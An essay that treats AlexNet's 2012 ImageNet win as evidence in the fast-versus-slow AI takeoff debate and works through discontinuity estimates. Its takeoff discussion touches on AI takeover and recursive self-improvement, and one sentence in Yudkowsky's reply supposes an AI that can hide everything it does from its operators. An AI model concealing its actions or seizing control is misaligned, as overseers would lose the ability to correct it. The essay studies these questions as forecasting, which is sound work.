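# The 2012 deep learning breakthrough as evidence about fast or slow AI takeoff

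## What happened in 2012, and what fast and slow takeoff mean

AlexNet is an image-recognition system that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto. They entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where it beat the next entry by about ten percentage points. It was a neural network, a kind of program that most computer vision researchers then thought unsuited to the job. Within a few years most of them had switched to neural networks.

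The episode has since become evidence in an argument about AI "takeoff", the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some people expect a sudden jump, probably made by one group. Others expect a run of smaller advances spread over many groups, with the world already changing a great deal along the way. Both camps can find something in 2012 that looks like a small version of what they expect.

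### The contest

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. By August 2014 it held about 14 million images under 21,841 noun concepts, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), a paper by the organisers of the contest based on the collection. The contest began in 2010 and used only 1,000 categories, with roughly 1.2 million images for training. PASCAL VOC, the earlier contest it was modelled on, had 20 categories and about 20,000 images. Every team trained on the same pictures, then sent its guesses for a separate test set to a server that held the answers. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that a big dataset does little by itself, because researchers can compare their methods directly only if they test them on the same held-out images.

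The scoring needs a little explanation. Labelling every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much, so each image has one official label. But a picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program that answers "apple" has not really made a mistake. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image. Top-5 error is the share of test images for which the official label is not among the five. If $d_{ij}$ is 0 when guess $j$ for image $i$ matches the label and 1 when it does not, then over $N$ images

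$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j} d_{ij}$$

so one correct guess out of five is enough. The organisers also tried a stricter score that counted only the first guess, and another that punished absurd mistakes more than near misses. All three put the entries in the same order, and from 2012 they kept only top-5.

Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), from AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, gives results from five untrained people who tried the task. Their errors ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. These figures are a rough guide, because the five were the researchers themselves and a few friends, and they had no time limit. The better of two annotators who had studied the categories got 5.1% wrong.

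### Hand-designed features and learned ones

The leading entries before AlexNet worked in stages, and people designed most of the stages. The program first computed descriptors at many points across the image. SIFT, the best known, is a hand-designed method that records the directions in which brightness changes within a small patch. The program then pooled the descriptors into one long list of numbers for the whole picture. One common choice, the Fisher vector, measures how an image's descriptors depart from a statistical model of typical ones. Only the last stage, a fairly simple classifier, learned from the labels which lists went with which category. The 2010 winner, from the company NEC, and the 2012 runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, both fit this outline. Teams improved by finding better descriptors and better ways to pool them, and by averaging several classifiers.

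A convolutional neural network starts from the raw red, green and blue values of the pixels and learns its own descriptors. It consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, and neurons at different positions share the same weights, so the layer in effect slides a small filter across the picture. Each later convolutional layer does the same to the output of the one before. During training, a procedure called backpropagation calculates for each image how the network's answer depends on every weight, and the program then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error.

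People still make design choices, such as how many layers to use and how large the filters should be. The design also assumes that the same pattern can appear anywhere in a picture and that nearby pixels are more closely related than distant ones. Such a network needs far fewer weights than one that connects everything to everything. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the 2012 paper on AlexNet, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton call these assumptions "strong and mostly correct". But nobody had to write a description of an edge. After training, AlexNet's first layer contained filters for edges at various angles and for blobs of colour, all learned from the labelled examples.

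The winners recall that most vision researchers did not think this could work on ordinary photographs. According to their prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the field expected a vision system to need careful design by someone who understood the task. They add that a leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. This is the winners' account of the people they beat, so it may be one-sided, but the contest entries are consistent with it, since the leading teams of 2010 and 2011 built on hand-designed features.

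### AlexNet and its result

AlexNet had eight layers with weights, five of them convolutional, and contained 650,000 neurons and 60 million adjustable parameters. The team trained it for between five and six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each, going through the 1.2 million images about 90 times. The cards limited the size of the network, which did not fit on one of them, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half the neurons on each card and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers.

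A network this large was slow to train and prone to overfitting. To speed up training, the team replaced the usual smooth response of a neuron with $f(x)=\max(0,x)$, which let a smaller test network reach the same training error six times faster. Overfitting is the tendency of a model with many parameters to memorise its training examples instead of learning something general, and it was a serious risk with 60 million parameters and 1.2 million images. To reduce it, the team trained on random crops and mirror images of each picture, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, though the copies were very similar to one another. They also used dropout, a technique Hinton's group had recently introduced, which switches off a random half of the neurons in certain layers at each training step so that no neuron depends too heavily on any particular other one.

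Krizhevsky and colleagues measured several of their changes separately and found that each had a small effect. Using two cards instead of one, which allowed a larger network, cut the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points. Making neighbouring filters compete cut it by another 1.2, and changing how the network pooled its outputs cut it by 0.3. They give no top-5 figure for leaving out dropout or the faster neurons, which may have mattered much more, since the team could not have trained a network of this size well without them. So the team's lead probably came from the general approach, run at a scale that had only recently become possible. That matters for the takeoff argument because data and computing power tend to grow gradually, while new ideas can bring sudden jumps.

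The size of the gap depends on which of two numbers one uses, and good sources use both.

| System | Top-5 error, 2012 contest |
|---|---|
| Runner-up: several classifiers on Fisher vectors, averaged | 26.2% |
| One AlexNet network | 18.2% |
| Five such networks, averaged | 16.4% |
| One network with an extra layer, trained first on the full ImageNet release | 16.6% |
| Seven networks, averaged, two of them trained first on the full release | 15.3% |

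(The figures for single networks come from validation images, but Krizhevsky and colleagues found that these differed from test results by no more than 0.1 points.)

The 16.4% entry used only the contest's own training images. For the 15.3% entry, the team also trained two networks on the Fall 2011 release of ImageNet, which had 15 million images in 22,000 categories. They adjusted these networks to the contest's 1,000 categories and averaged their predictions with those of the five networks from the 16.4% entry. The 15.3% figure is widely quoted because it is in the abstract of the 2012 paper. Russakovsky and colleagues list 16.4% in their table of results and mention 15.3% in a note about extra data. AI Impacts uses 15.3% in its 2020 page on human performance and 16.4% in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*.

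The 16.4% figure is better for judging the method because it excludes the extra data. The gap between 16.4% and 15.3% doesn't measure the effect of that data alone, because the 15.3% entry also averaged seven networks instead of five. AlexNet made 37% fewer errors than the runner-up at 16.4%, and 42% fewer at 15.3%. Even a single network would have won by eight points. Readers may also see a figure of 17.0%, which is the network's error rate on the 2010 test set, where the best earlier published result was 25.7%.

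Both 15.3% and 16.4% are much lower than the error rate of any other team in the contest's first three years, all of which got at least a quarter of the images wrong.

### What "takeoff" means

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. One way to classify takeoffs is by how long they last. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

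The debate has since adopted different meanings for these words, mostly because of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he says the disagreement is mostly about what happens *before* anyone builds very powerful AI. A slow takeoff comes after years in which somewhat weaker AI has already changed the world a great deal. A fast takeoff comes too abruptly for a long period of AI-driven economic change to precede it. A takeoff that Christiano would call slow can be over in a few years, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

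CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, distinguishes timelines, meaning when powerful AI arrives, from takeoff speed, meaning how abruptly things change around its arrival. Someone can therefore expect powerful AI soon and still expect a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for preferring that combination.

People often run together three further questions, and 2012 is a good case for pulling them apart.

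Whether capability jumps or climbs is a question about the technology alone. A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend, and AI Impacts measures its size by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. Speed is a separate matter, because capability can rise very fast without a discontinuity.

**Does one group make the gain, or do many?** *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) links this question to the one about jumps by describing the fast view as a breakthrough within a small group and the slow view as a continuous, distributed acceleration. The link predates that post. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recalls a 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson expected an AI revolution like the industrial one, with various people inventing and improving things over decades. Progress is local when one group both makes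 it and keeps it to itself. Three people at one university made AlexNet, but they put their graphics-card code online, so the gain was much less confined to them afterward.

*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes how quickly AI improves ("capabilities takeoff speed") from how quickly its effect on the world grows ("impact takeoff speed"). The two speeds can differ greatly even when AI improves without sudden jumps. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives an example in which AI substitutes perfectly for human workers and its output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. If we work backwards with human output held fixed, AI was producing about 1% as much as humans four years before that year began. The economy grows by roughly 10% in total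 over the first two of those four years, and by 80% over the next two. AI output grows at the same rate throughout, but someone watching only the economy would see little change until near the end.

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano similarly expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

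The test separates the two camps. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcribed discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the fast view, says he would happily argue that no four-year doubling will come first. He expects growth to stay near its usual rate until an abrupt end. He also objects to Christiano's remark that a slow takeoff means a larger impact *sooner*. The remark is true if one counts back from the arrival of superintelligence, but he says slow-takeoff views usually put the large impact later if one counts forward from the present.

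The test does not apply directly to 2012, because AlexNet lowered the error rate on one image benchmark while world output kept growing at a few percent a year.

The three questions seem to get different answers for 2012. In the 2017 reprint, the winners trace their system back to the neural networks of the 1980s, which in their view had failed for lack of labelled data and computing power. Both had been growing for decades. In 2012 they wrote that all their experiments suggested the results would improve if they simply waited for faster graphics cards and bigger datasets. This sounds like a description of steady progress. Yet the field had doubted that such a network could ever do the task, and by their account it switched to neural networks over "the next year or two". So progress may have been steady while opinion about it changed quickly, and it is not obvious which is the better guide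 to takeoff.

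## What each side's theory says an episode like 2012 should look like

An episode is evidence for a theory only if the theory made it more likely than the rival theory did. Most of the writing on takeoff came after 2012, but Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in 2008, four years before AlexNet, so anything they predicted there was a real forecast. Christiano published his argument for slow takeoff in 2018 and Yudkowsky answered it in 2021, when the result of the 2012 contest and what the field did next were already known. These later arguments help show which pattern each of them regards as normal, but they are not forecasts of 2012.

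### The 2008 debate

Hanson expected AI to develop as the Industrial Revolution did. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the debate, he thought each invention would give other people something to build on, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway, with no single moment at which the world changed. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own new abilities would together make it superintelligent within a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. In a takeoff like that, whoever had the first such AI would control what happened next.

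Hanson's position is easier to apply to 2012 than Yudkowsky's. It was a view of how innovation works in general, so it arguably covers an image-recognition contest too. Someone who held it in 2008 should have expected the winning error rate to fall through many contributions from many teams, with no single entry far ahead. This is a reconstruction, since Hanson was talking about whole economies. Yudkowsky's forecast starts from human-like AI, so taken literally it implies nothing about AlexNet, which could only sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

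Neither position, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, depends on neural networks winning. Hanson expected AI to begin with uploads, meaning human brains copied into computers. According to Astral Codex Ten, his position matters less now because machine learning has advanced so much faster than uploading. But Hanson could be wrong about the route to powerful AI and still be right about its pace. The fact that a neural network won in 2012 therefore does not help decide between the two men, though the way it won might.

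By 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had won the argument with Hanson. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he lists the expectations of Hanson's that he considers refuted: that AI would stay specialised by domain, that progress in the board game Go would be smooth, and that somebody would have a program nearly as good as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, before Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built it. This is an opponent's summary, so it may be unfair to Hanson. Yudkowsky also concedes that events from 2015 to 2020 were even further from Hanson's view than he had expected, "which sure is a case of me being wrong". Christiano chose those years for the comparison, and they don't include 2012.

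### The slightly worse version

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano, who took over the gradualist side of the debate, argues that it is usually easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would be almost as valuable. If many people are trying, somebody should build the worse version first, and the world should feel its effects before those of the better one. In his shorter summary, Christiano says this argument seems to have "a great historical track record", with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He says he would be pretty persuaded of fast takeoff if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as the arguments that nuclear weapons would be discontinuous.

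He also puts the argument in terms of money. If a company can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much and train an AI that would only transform the world, because they would have made enormous profits in those six months. He reasons the same way about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain speeds up the next. If one system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then a system from years earlier could have done so in a month and would have got there first.

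Christiano's case for slow takeoff assumes that people are looking for valuable capabilities. He thinks the best argument for fast takeoff is the comparison of humans with chimpanzees, whose brains differ rather little but whose effects on the world differ enormously. He answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large gains in those abilities could go unrealized until evolution happened to produce them. Companies will be trying to make AI useful from the start, so he expects them to make such gains as they become available.

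Christiano accepts that jumps happen. Yudkowsky suggested to him the case of a system that starts working only once its builders learn about batch normalization, a technique for keeping the signals inside a network at a steady scale. Christiano replied that this would happen "all the time" in individual projects but not at the state of the art, where teams have already made the easy improvements. He expects bigger jumps in areas where people have spent little, and he accepts that a new method can improve faster than the old one and overtake it. His example of a neglected area is Go, where a large laboratory took over from individual programmers and produced AlphaGo. Even there, he estimates the jump at a few years of progress.

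His remarks on Codex, the code-writing model OpenAI had released shortly before the 2021 discussion, show more clearly what he thinks a normal debut looks like. He called it a radically better demonstration than anything before it, but still not useful. He guessed that its value might ramp up quickly to something below $10 million a year and then double every year. In his view, people generally build the first version of a technology somewhat before it would be a really big deal, and then improve it. His theory therefore allows a sudden jump in what a demonstration can do, but he would find a sudden jump in economic value much harder to explain. AlexNet's 16.4% was a contest score, which is closer to a demonstration than to economic value.

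According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano still gives fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. His argument is about what usually happens, so a single exception would not refute it.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepts that precursors exist but denies that one with 95% of the technology must have close to 95% of the effect, or even 10%. He says nobody can point to an earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth of Amazon, or to a cryptocurrency from a year before Bitcoin that had nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. A precursor can have most of the technology but little of the effect for several reasons.

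Yudkowsky distinguishes continuity in a technology from continuity in what it can do. Most of AlphaGo's ingredients were familiar by the time DeepMind built it. He mentions matrix multiplication, Google's own AI chips and ReLUs, the fast-training neurons that AlexNet used. He argues that somebody could list many of AlphaGo's technical ancestors without finding a smooth series of programs that played Go almost as well. Christiano doubts that AlphaGo was a break from earlier progress. He would plot playing strength against time or research spending, and he guesses that the trend would roughly continue, though he admits that he does not know the history in much detail.

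An AI's effect on the world also does not always grow in proportion to its ability. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to behave itself, but one that can hide everything does not. AlphaFold 2, unlike its predecessor, was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape, but Yudkowsky thinks neither had much effect on the world because regulators, not scientists, set the pace for new medicines. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

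His sharpest example comes from nuclear physics. The multiplication factor $k$ of a chain reaction is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the present one, so that after $n$ generations

$$N_n = N_0\,k^n$$

Yudkowsky says a nuclear reactor behaves very differently at a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001. Starting from a million neutrons, after 10,000 generations there are about 45 at the lower factor and about 22 billion at the higher one. He thinks self-improving AI will cross a similar threshold, so an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or an hour, before one that is great at it. AlexNet did not improve itself, so this part of the reply does not bear on 2012.

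Yudkowsky guarantees that however abrupt a takeoff is, people will be able to look back and find earlier systems that presaged it. He says an almost-critical nuclear pile preceded the first critical one by about an hour. If he is right, then finding older convolutional networks with most of AlexNet's parts is no evidence against his view. It is not much evidence for his view either, because Christiano also expects such ancestors. The two disagree about how well those ancestors should have worked.

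### The cases each side chose

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano asked the other side for some canonical examples of a small group finding a decisive insight. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky answers with humans and chimpanzees, fission weapons, AlphaGo, the Wright brothers and AlphaFold 2. He also suggests Transformers, the network design behind GPT-3, in response to Christiano's separate claim that key insights have mattered relatively little in past applications of AI. He does not mention AlexNet in his answer.

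We can only guess why he left it out. Perhaps his other AI cases suit his argument better. He says AlphaFold 2's many ingredients may all have had precedents somewhere in the field, but only DeepMind knew how to combine them. AlexNet's recipe was much simpler, and its makers released the code. He may also not regard image recognition as the right kind of ability. Elsewhere in the exchange he describes gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, as memorising many shallow patterns wherever people can collect enormous datasets, and ImageNet is such a dataset. He says he would not be too surprised if in ten years such methods had produced "a bunch of neat stuff" without anything like general intelligence.

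Christiano's favourite cases don't include it either. Astral Codex Ten lists them as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, chess engines, inventions such as computers and ships, and world output. It calls this part of the dispute "reference class tennis". A reference class is the set of past cases used as a guide to a new one, and there are so many to choose from that each side can always answer with another. Yudkowsky had set out most of his cases in a 2013 essay, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and concluded that because they contradicted one another, people should reason about how AI works instead.

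One of his general claims fits 2012 fairly closely. At the end of the 2021 conversation, he said that many technologies appear as unprecedented prototypes in large fields because the competitors were all exploring the wrong part of the field. When the Wright brothers built their plane, plenty of people were spending money on travelling machines, but nobody was spending much on that kind. In a follow-up, he borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something people could know but few do, and complained that Christiano's argument requires there to be no secrets on the path to powerful AI.

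By this standard, large neural networks were something of a secret in 2012, because image recognition was a busy field and the winners used an approach that most of it had dismissed. Yudkowsky's own examples were aircraft, the first atomic pile and AlphaGo, so applying his standard to 2012 is a reconstruction. The fit is also imperfect, since LeCun and others had been publishing openly on such networks for years.

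Yudkowsky allows that things could go differently afterward. He can imagine that the path to powerful AI began with secrets and continues in a direction that dozens of competitors are now pursuing. He can also imagine somebody achieving something so impressive that everyone else reconsiders. He objects to treating that outcome as the default.

### Predictions have to come first

Yudkowsky had written that people who accept Hanson's kind of argument get "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. Christiano found this frustrating, and replied that if Yudkowsky wants to say that events proved him right and surprised other people, "you've got to be able to say something in advance". He was willing to accept that their disagreement might produce no testable differences before the end, but in that case he thought Yudkowsky should stop claiming credit for good predictions or blaming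 the other side for bad ones.

Yudkowsky partly accepts this fair complaint. His confident claims concern what happens after AI is well past human level. For the years before that, he is liable to extrapolate the same straight lines as everyone else, and he says he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano argues that someone who gives weight to so many exciting outcomes should be a little surprised each time the boring one happens. But Yudkowsky applies the same standard to Christiano. He says that being unsurprised by GPT-3 afterward does not count for much, and that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, earned credit by predicting it beforehand.

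With numbers, the two sides can at least work out what an event is worth. Christiano gives an example in which he assigns a 4% chance to each of eight surprising events and Yudkowsky assigns 12%. If none of them happens, the evidence favours Christiano by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.96}{0.88}\right)^{8}\approx 2$$

If exactly one happens, the calculation favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.6 (Christiano says roughly 1.5). So even after eight tests, someone who first thought the two equally reliable would lean only modestly towards one of them.

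They did find one real test. In the comments on their discussion, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that by the end of 2025 an AI would be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Christiano first said 4% or less and later moved to about 8%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores. Using the later figures, this one result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two or more. It is still only weak evidence about takeoff as a whole, since a person can be wrong about mathematics contests for reasons unrelated to self-improving AI.

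Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky made a numerical prediction like this about the 2012 contest beforehand, so anyone who uses the result as evidence has to guess what an honest supporter of each theory would have predicted in 2011.

### The predictions side by side

The table separates each man's stated general view from what that view implies about 2012. The entries marked "reconstructed" are inferences that either man might reject.

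| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the jump | Stated: small at the state of the art. Where a large laboratory enters a neglected area, perhaps a few years of progress. | Stated: some jumps will be large, as with AlphaGo. No prediction about how large, or on which benchmark. |
| Precursors | Stated: a slightly worse version comes first and is almost as useful. Reconstructed: neural networks should have come close to the best hand-designed systems shortly before 2012. | Stated: people can always find technical precursors, and these may have had little impact. Reconstructed: earlier networks may have had most of AlexNet's parts and done badly on ordinary photographs. |
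| Number of groups | Stated: many, when large sums are at stake. Reconstructed: several teams with similar networks at about the same time, unless very few people were working on them. | Stated: often one, exploring a part of the field that others neglect. Reconstructed: a single team from outside the mainstream. |
| Length of the lead | Reconstructed: short where there is a lot to gain, and possibly longer where the prize is small. | Stated for self-improving AI: nobody gets time to catch up. For ordinary products he expects some imitators. No prediction about how soon. |

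The entry on Christiano and leads comes from his remarks about chips. He agreed that competitors investing hundreds of billions find it hard to pull ahead of one another. He said TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, has a long lead because overtaking it would pay very little compared with the sums he expects AI to involve.

Many possible facts about 2012 would fit both theories. A large jump by three people with two graphics cards fits Yudkowsky's picture of a neglected area, and it fits Christiano's too if hardly anyone else was training large networks on photographs. Christiano expects other teams to copy a success quickly, and Yudkowsky's theory allows for that. The theories conflict most clearly over precursors. Christiano's makes it more likely than Yudkowsky's does that neural networks were already nearly matching hand-designed systems on similar tasks in 2010 or 2011, and less likely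 that networks of nearly the same design were getting poor results right up to the contest.

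## How large the 2012 jump was, and why the answer depends on the measure

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how large jumps tend to be, so comparing AlexNet with either view requires an estimate of how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. AI Impacts (2020) made three estimates, of about three, four and six years, which differ only in how they express the error rate. All three are below the ten years at which AI Impacts starts to report a discontinuity. The calculation uses only the winning scores of three contests, so it is easy to repeat, but small changes to those scores can raise the estimate above ten years.

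### The calculation

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the general procedure. For each new record, the researchers estimate the yearly rate of earlier progress, calculate how many years at that rate would have produced the new record, and subtract the years that actually passed. Suppose a machine's output is 600 units and has been growing by two units a year, and five years later a new model reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took only five, so the new model is 95 years ahead of the trend. Because of the subtraction, a technology that stands still for a century and then catches up to its earlier trend all at once does not count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts calls a lead of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large".

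For ImageNet, Russakovsky and colleagues list winning top-5 errors of 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. The contests were a year apart, so if $m$ is the error rate, or some function of it, AlexNet's lead over the trend in years is

$$D=\frac{m_{2012}-m_{2011}}{m_{2011}-m_{2010}}-1$$

The error fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and by 9.4 points between 2011 and 2012. At the 2010–2011 rate, the second drop would have taken 3.9 years, which is 2.9 years more than the one year it took. AI Impacts also did the calculation with the base-2 logarithm of the error and with its reciprocal.

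| How the error is expressed | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Second gain divided by first | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of images wrong | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Base-2 logarithm | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Reciprocal (of the percentage) | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

With AlexNet's other score, the 15.3% it reached with extra training data, the three results are 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years, also all below ten.

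### Which scale suits an error rate

The raw percentage is the number of mistakes per hundred images. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, each halving of the error rate is one unit, so a fall from 40% to 20% counts the same as a fall from 4% to 2%. The reciprocal of the error rate is the number of images a system labels for each mistake. The winning systems labeled 3.5 images per mistake in 2010, 3.9 in 2011 and 6.1 in 2012.

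The procedure assumes that progress would have followed a straight line, which makes little sense for the raw error percentage. At 2.4 points a year, the winning error would have reached zero by about 2022 and then become negative. AI Impacts also argues that going from 50% wrong to 49% is presumably easier than going from 2% to 1%. It considers the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate more plausible, but does not choose between them.

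Sarah Constantin, who has compared AI progress across many tasks, first claimed in *performance trends in ai* (srconstantin 2017) that image recognition was slowing down as it approached human accuracy. She then added a correction, because gains in accuracy have to shrink as accuracy nears 100%, however well the research is going. A few weeks later, in *more on progress in image recognition* (srconstantin 2017), she plotted the negative logarithm of the error instead, and the ImageNet results looked roughly like a straight line.

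She also preferred the logarithm because it makes the returns to computing power easier to see. If the error falls and computing power grows by fixed percentages each year, each doubling of computing power removes the same share of the remaining mistakes. She compared this with chess and Go, where programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is a measure of playing strength that is also roughly logarithmic.

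The right scale also depends on what the system is for. A company that pays people to correct every wrong label cares about the raw percentage, and on that scale AlexNet needed 9.4 fewer corrections per hundred images than the previous winner. Someone who leaves a system running unattended cares about how long it goes between mistakes, which the reciprocal of the error rate measures. In 2011 the contest results could not settle which scale was right, because there were only two results and a straight line passes through any two points on any scale.

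### A trend made of two points

AI Impacts looks for a discontinuity only when a record has at least two earlier points. AlexNet has exactly two, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before it "entirely ambiguous". The formula divides by the earlier gain, which was small, so a slightly different score in 2011 would change the answer a lot.

| If the 2011 winner had scored | Raw percentage | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
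|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6% | 1.3 years | 2.0 years | 2.9 years |
| 25.8% (actual) | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 27.0% | 7.8 years | 10.5 years | 14.2 years |

If the 2011 winning error rate had been 1.2 points higher, the 2012 jump would have equaled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate on two of the three measures. The jump reaches ten years on the reciprocal measure if the 2011 error rate is 26.6%, and on the raw percentage if it is 27.2%.

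Luck in the choice of test images could hardly have caused a difference of that size, because the 2011 test set had 100,000 images and the standard error of a score near 26% was about 0.14 points. But the winning score also depended on which teams entered. Russakovsky and colleagues list only four entries for 2011, and NEC, the 2010 winner, is not among them. The 2011 winner was Xerox's European research centre, which had come second in 2010 with 33.6% and improved by nearly eight points in a year. The next team, from the University of Amsterdam, scored 31.0%, which was worse than NEC's 2010 score. Without Xerox, the contest would have shown no progress before AlexNet, and the formula would have had no positive rate to divide by.

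The organisers also changed the test's categories. Between 2010 and 2011 they replaced 321 of the 1,000, removing ones like "New Zealand beach" where it was hard to say exactly where the object was in the picture. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with breeds of dog. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the results comparable across years because the number of categories and the amount of training data stayed about the same. That is reasonable for a general picture of progress, but the rate in the denominator comes from the 2010 and 2011 tests, which shared only about two-thirds of their categories.

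Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested a network on the 2010 images, which lets us check how much the changes in categories matter. The network got 17.0% wrong, against 25.7% for the best previously published result. If we take 25.7% as the state of the art in 2011, the error rates on this unchanged test are 28.2% in 2010, 25.7% in 2011 and 17.0% in 2012. That puts AlexNet 2.5, 3.5 or 4.8 years ahead, slightly less than before, so the changes in categories probably did not create the jump.

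It is harder to know whether hand-designed methods were still improving. The three best teams using them in 2012 had error rates of 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%, all slightly worse than the winning rate in 2011. One of the three, Xerox, now working with the French institute INRIA, had gone from 25.8% to 27.1%. The dog breeds may have made the test harder. These methods may also have been close to their limit, in which case the progress between 2010 and 2011 overstates how much more they could have improved.

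Over all three contests, methods other than neural networks reduced the error rate from 28.2% to 26.2% in two years. At that rate, they would have needed about 10 more years to reach AlexNet's 16.4% if progress is measured by the raw percentage, 13 by its logarithm and 17 by its reciprocal. AI Impacts instead follows the best score by any method, but this comparison is a sensible way to measure how far ahead neural networks were, and it uses only real scores.

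So AI Impacts' three figures, all below ten years, show only that the data do not establish a ten-year discontinuity, not that there wasn't one. AI Impacts separately labels a case "robust" when a researcher judges that a new point clearly departs from an established trend. AlexNet would be a poor candidate for that label even with a 14-year jump, because nobody in 2011 could have drawn the trend with any confidence.

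### Jump or change of slope

The contests after 2012 are more informative than the two before it. If AlexNet was a one-time jump, yearly gains should have returned afterward to about the size of the gain between 2010 and 2011. If it began a period of faster progress, later gains should have been about as large as the 2012 gain. In the table below, the scores up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues and the later ones from *Introduction to Computer Vision*.

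| Year | Winning error | Fall in percentage points | Halvings of the error | Images per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | | 3.5 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.13 | 3.9 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 0.65 | 6.1 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 0.49 | 8.5 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 0.80 | 14.9 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 0.91 | 28.0 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.7 a year | 0.33 a year | 44.4 |

On the logarithmic scale, 2012 looks like the first year of a faster trend. The error fell by 0.65 halvings that year and by an average of 0.73 halvings a year over the next three. The gain in 2013 was somewhat smaller than AlexNet's, and those in 2014 and 2015 were larger.

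The 2012 gain looks different on the other two scales. In raw percentage points it was by far the largest of the series, about twice the average of the next three years, so it looks like a jump followed by progress still somewhat faster than before. In images per mistake it was the smallest gain after 2011, and progress kept accelerating until 2015, so AlexNet's contribution looks modest next to what followed.

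The winning error fell to 3.57% in 2015, and how far ahead of the old trend that was depends heavily on the scale. At the pace of 2010 to 2011, the error would have reached that level in about 2020 if we extend the raw percentage, in 2033 if we extend the logarithm, and in 2084 if we extend the reciprocal. On the logarithmic scale, the field was therefore about 18 years ahead in 2015. Only four of those years came from AlexNet, and the rest came from gains over the next three contests.

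AI Impacts recalculates the earlier rate at each new point instead of adding up leads in this way, so each gain becomes part of the trend before the next one is measured. When I apply that rule to the logarithm, the winners of 2013, 2014 and 2015 are each less than a year ahead of the updated trend. AI Impacts also treats two unusually fast gains in a row as the start of a new, faster trend. Under that rule, someone following the contest would have switched to a steeper trend line after 2013.

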